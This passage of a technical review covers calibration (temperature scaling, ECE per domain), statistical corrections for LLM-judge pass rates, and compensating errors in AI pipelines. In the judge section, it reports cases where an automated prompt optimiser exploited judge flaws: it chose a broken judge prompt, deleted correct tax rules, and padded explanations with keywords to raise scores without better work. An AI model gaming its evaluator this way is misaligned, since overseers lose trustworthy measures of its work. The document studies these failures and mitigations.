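A low ECE can be uninformative. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) tested a system that searches Wikipedia for passages and extracts an answer from them. It answered about a third of the questions correctly, and scaling its confidences with a single temperature cut its ECE from 27.1% to 4.0%. On questions from a different dataset, scaling put every confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the overall accuracy of about 25%. Correct and wrong answers fell into the same bins, so users could not tell them apart by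 confidence.

Si and colleagues proposed MacroCE, which averages the mean shortfall from 100% confidence on correct answers and the mean confidence on wrong answers. Temperature scaling barely changed it, from 43.6% to 42.5%. In the two-group example, it is 50% both before and after the fit, as it always is when all answers have the same confidence. But MacroCE also penalises justified uncertainty. Even perfectly calibrated confidences of 95% and 65% for the two groups would score about 43%. It is therefore better seen as a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than as a replacement for ECE.

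A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction, including the correct ones. In *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) addressed this by predicting a separate temperature for each input. They trained a small extra network on held-out images to lower confidence where the classifier was likely to be wrong and raise it where it was likely to be right. This also improved the overall ECE.

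*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) fits one temperature for each domain, meaning a group of data from a particular source or condition. It then trains a simple regression to predict the temperature from an image's features, so the system does not need to know a new image's domain. On microscope images of cells, one classifier's average ECE within a domain was 26.2% without correction, 9.8% with a single temperature and 2.9% with this method. On artificially corrupted photographs, a single temperature did not help one classifier, whose average ECE was 6.9% without it, 7.0% with it and 3.9% with this method.

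### Language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has found the same pattern in language models. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, built a family of small models that choose between listed options. The models take the logits of the option letters and turn them into probabilities, so temperature scaling applies directly. For each model, Yan and Guo fitted one temperature on 1,993 labelled decisions and tested it on 307,900 others. These are the results for their smallest model without text extraction, with a fitted temperature of 1.108:

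| Domain | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 1.07% | 0.28% |
| General | 3.03% | 1.69% |
| Medical | 0.17% | 1.13% |
| Legal | 5.70% | 4.03% |
| Finance | 1.50% | 3.06% |

The overall ECE after scaling is lower than the ECE in any of the four domains. Before scaling, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general decisions, while its average confidence matched its accuracy on medical decisions, which make up about two-thirds of the test. Scaling reduced the general overconfidence to 1.4 points but made the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions, and the two errors cancelled within the bins.

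Yan and Guo tested six models in this way. Overall ECE fell in all six, but in five of them it rose in at least one domain. The largest model that also extracts text had the lowest overall ECE, at 0.14%, but its medical ECE rose from 0.16% to 0.90%. Most of these errors are only a percentage point or two, so few users would notice them. The legal figures are less certain than the others because the legal part of the test has only about 4,300 decisions.

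The domains in that study were known in advance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a model to find regions of hidden miscalibration, and also tried temperature scaling on the 12 language models they studied. The scaling improved calibration overall but often worsened it on questions where the confidence had been about right. For one model, the regions they found had much larger errors than the dataset's own categories of helpfulness and harmlessness questions. In several model families, calibration varied more between kinds of question in the larger models, so developers can't assume that a bigger model will fix the problem.

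Another way to divide the questions is by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covers eight model families and more than 100 languages, and reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. A temperature fitted mostly on English questions may therefore be wrong for many users.

The labels can also cause a gap. Validation sets usually record one correct label per item, even where people disagree. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) tests temperatures fitted on such labels against the full spread of human answers, and finds that miscalibration remains in all nine configurations tested. The largest language model in those tests had only 340 million parameters, so the size of the gap may differ in current models.

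### Calibration and deferral

Many systems use confidence to decide which cases to hand to a person, which is called deferral. Temperature scaling often can't improve deferral, even when it improves calibration. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested this on a model that marks blood vessels in images of the retina and defers uncertain pixels to a clinician. One measure of uncertainty came from running the network 30 times with random parts switched off, and the other came from running it on six flipped or rotated copies of the image.

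The fitted temperatures were about 1.2 and 1.35, which suggests mild overconfidence, yet scaling barely changed the ECE. Maganti's figures for the first method are inconsistent (the ECE stays at 0.038 in one place and rises from 0.035 to 0.043 in another), but it doesn't improve in either case. Deferral didn't improve either, because scaling keeps the pixels in the same order of uncertainty and the deferral rules depend almost entirely on that order. Changing the deferral rule had a much larger effect. With the first uncertainty measure, a fixed cut-off deferred 33% of pixels and reduced the error rate on the rest by 27%, while a rule that also considered how close each prediction was to the borderline deferred only 11% and reduced the error rate by 49%. The study is small, with four images used to fit the temperature and 20 for the main test.

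Yan and Guo also found that a model with worse calibration can be better at deferral. Among their three models without text extraction, the largest had the worst overall ECE after scaling, at 0.98%, but was the best at ranking its answers by confidence. When they dropped the least confident 20% of each model's decisions, the largest model's accuracy on the rest was 94.7%, compared with 92.5% for the smallest, which had the best ECE.

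Scaling changes which answers a fixed cut-off selects, so developers have to move the cut-off when they correct the confidences, as in the report's first threshold example. The system then selects the same answers as before. In a yes-or-no task, for example, a cut-off of 0.80 after scaling with $T = 1.585$ is equivalent to a cut-off of 0.90 before it.

### The case for one number, and the cost of more

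A single temperature is still a sensible default. It takes a fraction of a second to fit, and one parameter is unlikely to overfit. It also can't reduce accuracy, and Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits with this guarantee.

More flexible corrections can make calibration worse when data is scarce. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the logits by a matrix of fitted numbers and adds a fitted offset to each. For a classifier of 200 bird species, this means 40,200 parameters, which Guo and colleagues fitted on 2,897 images. The ECE rose from 9.2% to 21.1%, whereas a single temperature reduced it to 1.9%. When they fitted one factor per category instead, the factors were almost equal, so one number was enough there. This is good evidence that the possible answers don't need separate corrections, but different kinds of question still might.

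Yan and Guo recommend reporting ECE for each domain and fitting a temperature per domain wherever the system knows the domain of an incoming question. The main drawback is the amount of labelled data this requires. If accuracy is around 80%, measuring it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 labelled answers per domain, so four domains would need about 6,000 and 100 languages about 150,000. With 300 answers, the margin is about 4.5 points, which is as large as many of the errors the correction is meant to remove. Yu and colleagues excluded domains with fewer than 300 images from one of their datasets, which left 44 of the 323 domains.

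Other methods need further training as well as labels. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) fine-tunes the language model itself, and one of its experiments used 2,000 questions for training and another 1,000 for calibration. Multicalibration goes further than separate temperatures by requiring confidence to be right in each of many groups, which may overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models, starting from a chosen set of groups and adding more.

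A temperature for each domain still corrects only an average, so errors can cancel within a domain as they did across domains. It also doesn't change the model's answers. With separate temperatures in the two-group example, the model's confidence on hard questions would match its accuracy of 65%, but it would still get 35% of them wrong.

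## Judge models whose mistakes cancel in the pass rate

Calibration error is easy to compute when every question has a known answer. But somebody has to decide whether a summary, a piece of legal advice or the record of an agent's work is good enough. (An agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by using websites.) Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model, the judge. The judge's prompt contains the task, the answer and a list of grading criteria. The judge outputs a pass or a fail, or a score that counts as a pass above some threshold. The pass rate is the share of answers that pass.

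### Tuning a judge to human grades

Developers can check a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers. If the judge passes 70% of the answers and the people pass 60%, the developers can tighten the criteria or raise the threshold until the judge passes 60% too. Some threshold will almost always come close, because it can be set anywhere between passing every answer and failing every answer. But equal pass rates only mean that the judge wrongly fails as many answers as it wrongly passes.

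Comparing the grades answer by answer is stricter because a wrong pass can't offset a wrong fail, but it can still favour a useless judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt of a judge that scores code from 1 to 5, and kept the version whose scores were closest to human scores. One rewrite replaced all the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no usable scores, so the evaluation software filled in a 3 every time. The human scores tended to be closer to 3 than the original judge's 4s and 5s were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The program therefore chose the broken prompt, and only a human audit revealed the problem.

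Even sensible rewrites helped little. A later series of tests used 54 code directories, of which engineers had scored 15 and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39. Four rounds of changes to the criteria never raised exact agreement above its starting value of 46.3%. Asking for the reasoning before the score raised it to 51.9%. A prompt tuned on a subset of 15 directories reached 80% agreement on that subset but 51.9% on the full set, which is ordinary overfitting.

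### The pass-rate equation

Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate, the share of answers that really are good. The judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity $q_0$ is the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge therefore passes $q_1\theta$ of all answers correctly and $(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$ of them wrongly, and its reported pass rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

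Suppose $\theta = 0.6$, $q_1 = 0.8$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. Out of 100 answers, 60 are good, and the judge passes 48 of them and fails 12. It passes 12 of the 40 bad answers and fails the other 28. The judge therefore passes 60 answers in total, which matches the number of good answers even though it misgrades 24.

The trouble starts when the developers use this judge on other agents. We can rewrite the equation as a straight line:

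$$p = (1-q_0) + J\theta, \qquad J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$$

The slope $J$, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 0.5 here, so the judge halves every real difference between agents. It reports an agent that is truly at 90% as 75%, and one at 30% as 45%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an imperfect judge reports the right rate only at

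$$\theta = \frac{1-q_0}{2-q_0-q_1}$$

The judge reports too high a pass rate for agents whose true rate is below this point and too low a rate for agents above it. In the example, the point is 0.6. When developers fit the judge to match one agent's true pass rate, they move the point to that rate, but the slope can still be far from 1.

The following judges all report 60% for an agent that is truly at 60%:

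| Sensitivity | Specificity | Answers misgraded | Report for an agent at 90% | Report for an agent at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 12% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 24% | 75% | 45% |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 48% | 60% | 60% |

The judge in the last row passes 60% of answers at random without reading them.

Without human grades, $\theta$ is also unknown, so one observed number has to determine three unknowns. A reported rate of 60% also fits an agent at 20% whose judge passes every good answer and half the bad ones, or an agent at 90% whose judge has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.85. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that, without outside information about the judges' accuracy, verdicts from any number of judges and prompts are consistent with any $\theta$ between 0 and 1. This is because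 the same verdicts could always have come from judges that ignore whether an answer is good.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know $q_0$ and $q_1$, we can solve the equation for $\theta$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

For the agent reported at 75%, this gives $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

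To use it, developers need answers that people and the judge have both graded. They estimate $q_1$ from the good answers and $q_0$ from the bad ones, so they need a reasonable number of each. If only 10% of answers are bad, people must grade about 1,000 to find 100 bad ones.

The estimates of $q_0$ and $q_1$ have sampling errors, which the formula passes on. With $n$ answers graded by the judge alone, and $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad answers graded by people too, the variance is approximately

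$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2 q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. In the running example, with 100 good and 100 bad human-graded answers, the 95% margin is about 12 points either way even if the judge grades an unlimited number. Lee and colleagues mention a case in which about 200 labels bring the full width of the interval below 10 points. But the corrected pass rate in that case is zero, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero.

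In their simulations, the correction works when its assumptions hold. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7, 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values of $\theta$.

However, grading by hand often takes fewer human labels. To get the margin in the running example down to 5 points, the developers would need about 1,100 labels for the correction, but only about 370 if people graded a random sample of the agent's answers instead. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to save any human labels. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval,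 an easier benchmark.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and tested model. The correction needed fewer human labels than direct grading in only 6 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even these figures are optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough bad answers.

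A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 answers about 80% of these questions correctly, so a judge that passes nearly every answer will look accurate even though it is bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

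Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the pass rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People grade a random sample of the agent's answers, and the developers measure how far the judge's pass rate on that sample exceeds the human one. They then subtract the excess from the judge's pass rate on the remaining answers:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - (\hat p_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{sample}})$$

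where $\bar y_{\text{sample}}$ is the human pass rate on the sample. For the agent at 90%, the judge passes about 75% of the sample and people pass 90%. The excess is $-15$ points, and the corrected rate is 90%.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar y_{\text{sample}} + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{sample}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is plain PPI, and with $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the human grades. Developers choose the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. The Rogan–Gladen formula has no such safeguard, because it divides by $J$ even when $J$ is very small.

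Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance, provided that people grade a random sample of the same answers. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. The human votes on a random 10% of each set, 40 to 50 votes, served as labels, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

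| Method | Width of the interval for the win rate |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that wide gives almost no information about which model people prefer. PPI++ doesn't show that the judges helped either, since by the usual formula, 40 to 50 human votes alone give a 90% interval about 0.25 wide. The judges were weak, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46, so even good statistical methods can't extract much from their verdicts.

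A PPI correction is only valid for the agent it was estimated on. If the developers reused the 15-point correction for the agent with a true pass rate of 30%, which the judge reports as 45%, they would get 60%. Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer for both agents from a single set of labels, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both. Lee and colleagues simulated a case where the labelled answers had a different true pass rate from the answers under test, and found that PPI was biased while Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased.

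### When the judge's errors depend on the agent

Developers who label one agent's answers and reuse the error rates for all the others save a lot of work, but they assume that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every agent. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out what happens if it doesn't. Let $q_1$ and $q_0$ be the rates from the labelled data and $q_1'$ and $q_0'$ the rates for the new agent. With unlimited data, the Rogan–Gladen estimate for the new agent is wrong by

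$$\frac{\theta(q_1' - q_1) + (1-\theta)(q_0 - q_0')}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose the new agent also has a 60% success rate but takes longer routes to its solutions, and the judge recognises only 60% of its successes instead of 80%. The judge reports 48%, which is 12 points too low. The correction lowers this to 36%, which is 24 points too low, so it doubles the error.

A drop of this size is plausible. AgentRewardBench contains expert grades and judge verdicts for agents that use websites. According to an earlier analysis of this data, which Ameur and colleagues cite but did not rerun, three judges had sensitivities of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the records and 18% to 48% on the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since long records probably differ in other ways too.

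Ameur and colleagues then simulated four agents that produce different kinds of records. They gave the Rogan–Gladen formula the exact error rates of the labelled data, so more labels could not have improved it. Its bias still reached 24.5 points for one agent, and it never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 runs.

As a remedy, Ameur and colleagues have people grade a random sample of every agent's work, with a known chance of selection for each record. A statistical model predicts the human grade for every record, and the differences between predicted and actual grades in the sample are used to correct the average predicted grade, much as in PPI. This reduced the bias to below 0.3 points. In another simulation, they divided the records into 48 types by length, task and use of tools, and corrected each type separately where they had enough labels. The average error was 18.8 points with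 600 labels and 7.7 points with 4,800. Grading a random 12% of the target agent's records reduced the average error to about 2 points. These results are all partly synthetic, and Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live judges are still needed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same failure with real judges. Fiedler compared two small models on MMLU-Pro biology questions, which have known answers. Gemma 3 scored 76.6% and Qwen 2.5 scored 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer. It passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct solutions but only 74.6% of Gemma's.

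| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from both models | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

When two models share one set of error rates, the corrected difference between them is the raw difference divided by $J$. If the raw difference has the wrong sign, the correction keeps that sign and makes the difference larger. Only PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval still misses the true value. Reusing labels from another model doesn't solve the problem for PPI++, because Fiedler shows that the version that does so without bias under a constant judge is the Rogan–Gladen formula.

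A comparison between two models can also be accurate by accident. On law questions, the true lead was 2.6 points and the raw pass rates gave 2.5, even though Mistral Large had considerably overestimated both models. The two overestimates cancelled in the difference, as wrong passes and wrong fails do in a pass rate.

Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model before sharing labels. A clear difference in $J$ is a good reason not to share them, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, and the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

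### Judges near chance and faulty human labels

The correction also fails when the judge barely separates good answers from bad. It divides by $J$, so an error of 2 points in the reported pass rate becomes 4 points at $J = 0.5$ and 20 points at $J = 0.1$, and the correction is undefined at $J = 0$. For Gemma's biology answers, $J$ was 0.09, with an interval that included zero. When Fiedler corrected Gemma's pass rate with Gemma's own labels, the interval ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ works better here because it relies more on the human grades, but the judge's labels then add almost nothing.

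Both corrections treat the human grades as the truth. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer compare three human annotators with experts' settled verdicts on whether 1,000 chatbot responses were toxic. The annotators agreed with the experts on 84% to 86% of the responses, while GPT-4 agreed with them on 82%. The experts called 65.0% of the responses toxic, but one annotator called only 53.6% toxic. If developers used that annotator's labels, both PPI and Rogan–Gladen would converge on 53.6%, which is 11 points too low, and having the annotator label more responses would not remove the error. Tuning a judge's prompt until its rate matched the annotator's would produce the same error.

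### Reporting a range

If developers can't measure the error rates exactly, they may still be confident that the sensitivity is at least some value $a$ and the specificity at least some value $b$. This is enough for a range. The judge passes at least $a\theta$ of all answers, so $\theta$ can't exceed $p/a$. It fails at least $b(1-\theta)$ of them, which gives a lower limit:

$$\frac{p + b - 1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{p}{a}$$

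(Limits below 0 are set to 0, and limits above 1 are set to 1.) Statisticians call this approach partial identification. With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.7$, the true pass rate lies between 43% and 75%. Grading more answers with the judge doesn't narrow this range, because the range comes from what the developers don't know about the judge.

In the toxicity data, GPT-4 flagged 56.2% of the responses. Using its measured sensitivity and specificity as minimum values, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer get a range of 49.7% to 70.7% for the true rate. Allowing for sampling error in those two values widens it to between 46.8% and 74.4%. Both ranges contain the experts' 65.0%. A range more than 20 points wide can't distinguish two similar agents. But it remains correct for a new agent as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't fall below the minimum values, whereas a Rogan–Gladen estimate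 needs them to stay the same.

Ranges also help when a whole class of answers has no human labels. In a simulated example by Ameur and colleagues, nobody had labelled an agent's long records, which made up 20% of the total. The pass rate had to be between 44.5%, if all of the long records were failures, and 64.5%, if all were successes. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying error rates from short records to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

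### Why agreement between judges doesn't settle it

Developers often use several judges and trust a verdict when the judges agree. This would work well if the judges made their mistakes independently. Ameur and colleagues restate a classical result that, under that condition, three judges are enough to recover the true pass rate without human labels, provided each is better than chance.

Language models don't make their mistakes independently, partly because they learn from much of the same text. In the toxicity data, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 all missed the same toxic response 14.2% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would do so about 4.5% of the time. All three wrongly flagged the same harmless response 4.3% of the time, compared with an expected 0.3%. Unanimous errors on harmless responses were therefore about 16 times as common as independence would suggest.

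Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem either, because voting strengthens whichever verdict the judge already gives more often. If a judge recognises a certain kind of success only 36% of the time, the majority of three independent attempts recognises it about 30% of the time.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, give a mathematical reason why more data on agreement can't help. They model each set of scores as a mixture of two hidden factors, the quality of the answer and something irrelevant that the judges also respond to, such as its length. Swapping the roles of the two factors in this model leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so even an unlimited number of scores can't reveal whether the judges agree about quality or about length.

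Deliberately editing the answers can reveal judges' biases. Shin and Sala lengthen or reformat an answer while keeping its content, and have the same judges score both versions. Any consistent change in the scores then comes from the length or format, and their method gives less weight to the patterns of scores that change with such edits. They tested it on 12 datasets with panels of 11 or 20 small open models. Compared with the best earlier way of combining judges, it reduced the average error by up to 26.8% on numerical scores and raised accuracy by up to 5.3 points on yes-or-no and preference tasks, though it was slightly worse on one dataset. The method works only for biases that somebody has thought to test, and an edit that accidentally changes an answer's quality will distort its results.

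### An optimisation loop that removed correct rules

Many teams now also let a program rewrite an agent's prompt to raise the judge's score, so a grading error can change what the agent does as well as how it is scored. Wahi describes a case from software that checks whether contracts comply with legal rules.

Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a data pipeline converted their comments into reference labels. The pipeline searched each record for a particular piece of text and labelled the clause acceptable if that text was missing, even when the reviewer had written that the clause broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires, but the pipeline labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, and the judge counted this as a false alarm because it contradicted the label.

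The optimisation program treated the false alarm as a fault to fix and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score rose, but the agent became worse at the job. The judge had applied its reference label faithfully, so improving the judge's prompt or its agreement with the labels would not have helped.

In another case from the same work, the error was in the judge, which gave too much weight to certain keywords when it compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those words. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not improve. When a judge makes the same error every time, an optimiser can often raise the score more easily by exploiting the error than by improving the work.

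Wahi's account is a field report on private systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, and it does not include the number of violations the agent missed after losing its tax rules. Wahi now uses fixed mechanical checks that can reject a change even if a language model has approved it. For example, they limit the number of edits and undo changes that lower the pass rate. The checks rejected or reversed 13 changes across about 50 rounds of optimisation. A check for a lower pass rate would not have caught the deletion of the tax rules, because the deletion raised the pass rate. Held-out contracts would not have exposed the loss either if the same pipeline had mislabelled them.

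## Pipelines in which one component is tuned around another's faults

In Wahi's contract software, an optimiser changed an agent to suit a faulty label. Something similar can happen in the many AI systems that are pipelines, where each component works on the output of the one before it. If developers tune a late component on the final output alone, it can learn to undo the mistakes an early component regularly makes.

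Suppose a company uses a scanner to read the total on each invoice and a small payment model to decide how much to pay. The scanner drops the decimal point on invoices from one supplier, so it reads $150.00 as $15,000. This supplier sends 20 of every 100 invoices. The payment model receives the supplier's name and the total, and it learns from past payments to divide this supplier's totals by 100. All 100 payments are then correct, although the scanner misreads 20 invoices.

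Later, the developers repair the scanner. The payment model still divides by 100, so the supplier receives $1.50 instead of $150. The repair has raised the scanner's accuracy from 80% to 100% but lowered the whole system's from 100% to 80%. Retraining the payment model would fix this, but developers who watch only the final score may decide that the repair was a mistake and undo it.

### The image captioning study

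*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) studies a system with three components that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the image and gives each word a score. A language model, which has no access to the image, turns the words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then compares the captions with the image and picks one.

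Crowdworkers rated the captions for 1,000 images from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a caption as satisfactory if most workers gave it a 4 or 5, and 57.8% of captions were. They wanted to know which component to improve, but building better versions of all three would have taken a lot of engineering, so they had people stand in for the improved components. Workers corrected the detector's word lists, removed clumsy or implausible captions from the language model's output, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction into the rest of the system and had workers rate the new captions.

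| Component that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had assumed that a better detector would help more than a better reranker.

Some repairs made captions worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the teddy bear on top of a computer. After workers corrected the list, the caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. Nushi and colleagues explain that the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person.

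They also warn that fixing one component can make the system worse when developers have tuned a later component to suppress its errors. The teddy bear example doesn't prove that this happened, because the developers had trained the three components separately. The wrong word may have hidden a weakness in the language model by chance. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, discuss the same example and find it hard to give a causal explanation. They trace the wider problem to missing specifications. In ordinary software, a specification states which output is correct for each input, so fixing one part may expose bugs elsewhere but should never make the whole less correct. A learned model has no such specification and may learn to compensate for common mistakes in its inputs.

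### Component substitution as a diagnostic

The captioning study uses component substitution, in which developers replace one component's output with a correct one, rerun every later component and compare the final scores. If the score rises, the component's errors were reaching the final output. If it stays the same, later components may already correct those errors or may be unable to use the better input. If it falls, the later components do better with the faulty output than with the correct one.

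Replacing two components together gives more information. Let $S_0$ be the system's current score, $S_A$ and $S_B$ the scores with one component replaced, and $S_{AB}$ the score with both replaced. The interaction between the two changes is

$$I = S_{AB} - S_A - S_B + S_0$$

If the effects of the two changes add up, $I$ is zero. In the invoice example, $S_0$ is 100% and repairing only the scanner gives 80%. Replacing only the payment model with one that passes totals on unchanged also gives 80%, because the scanner's misreadings now reach the payments. Making both changes gives 100%, so $I$ is 40 percentage points. Compensating errors are a likely cause when two changes each lower the score alone but not together.

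In the captioning system, the three repairs gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 points when made separately, a total of 27.5, and 29.1 points when made together. Interactions therefore made little difference to the overall score, although they spoiled individual captions.

The full set of human corrections cost $1,850. Substitution is easier when a test set already includes correct intermediate outputs. *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that solve business optimisation problems, lets testers supply correct outputs for the early stages and score only the later ones. Developers can also replace the component itself. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), which describes a year of running such systems in a large business, reports that changing one model at a time greatly sped up improvement because teams could isolate the effect of each change.

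If a pipeline scores lower after a faulty component is replaced with a better one, that doesn't by itself prove that a later component was tuned around the old one's faults. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) reports that irrelevant passages returned by strong search components mislead the answering model more than those returned by weak ones. A better search component can therefore cause new errors in a model that nobody tuned to the old one.

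### Better parts that make the system worse

Retraining would have fixed the payment model. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) asked in *Fixes That Fail* whether improving an early model can harm a system even after developers retrain the later models. They call such a change a self-defeating improvement.

Let $L(w,v)$ be the expected loss of a late model $w$ that receives the outputs of an early model $v$, and let $L^*$ be the lowest loss that any system could achieve. Wu and colleagues split the difference into three parts:

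$$L(w,v)-L^* = \underbrace{L(w^\dagger,v)-L^*}_{\text{upstream}} + \underbrace{L(w^\dagger_H,v)-L(w^\dagger,v)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(w,v)-L(w^\dagger_H,v)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

Here $w^\dagger$ is the best possible late model for $v$'s outputs, and $w^\dagger_H$ is the best one of the type that the developers use, such as classifiers that separate two classes with a straight line. The upstream error comes from flaws in $v$'s outputs, the approximation error from the restricted type of late model, and the estimation error from the late model's limited training data. An update can make $v$ more accurate by its own measure and still raise any of these errors. For example, the new outputs may be closer to the truth but arranged so that no straight line separates the classes.

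If a late model takes inputs from two early models, the best choice for one depends on the errors of the other. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example in which two early classifiers make opposite mistakes and the late model combines their outputs into perfect predictions. When a more accurate classifier replaces one of them, the late model gets worse, even after retraining. This example is the only place where the paper shows errors that cancel.

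The paper's experiment on real data uses a system for self-driving cars. An early model compares images from two cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far the same point shifts between the images. Nearer objects have larger disparities. Later models use these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. Wu and colleagues trained one version of the early model to minimise errors in depth and another to minimise errors in disparity, and fully retrained the detectors for each. Detection is scored by average precision, where higher is better.

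| Measure | Early model trained on depth | Early model trained on disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error, all distances | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Car detection, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Car detection, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrian detection, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| The same, trained only on pedestrians within 20 metres | 30.53 | 34.20 |

Wu and colleagues attribute the worse car detection to mismatched losses. The disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most cars are relatively far away, so the average error fell because of improvements at nearby pixels, which matter less for finding cars.

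The researchers attribute the worse pedestrian detection to the limits of the detector, the downstream model. The test counts only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the disparity estimates had improved. But the detector also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had probably become noisier, and this seems to have made it worse at recognising near ones. When the researchers removed distant pedestrians from the training data, the better disparity model led to better detection. The experiment therefore shows that improving one component can make the whole system perform worse, but it does not show that the components' errors had been cancelling out.

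### An answering model that relied less on its search results

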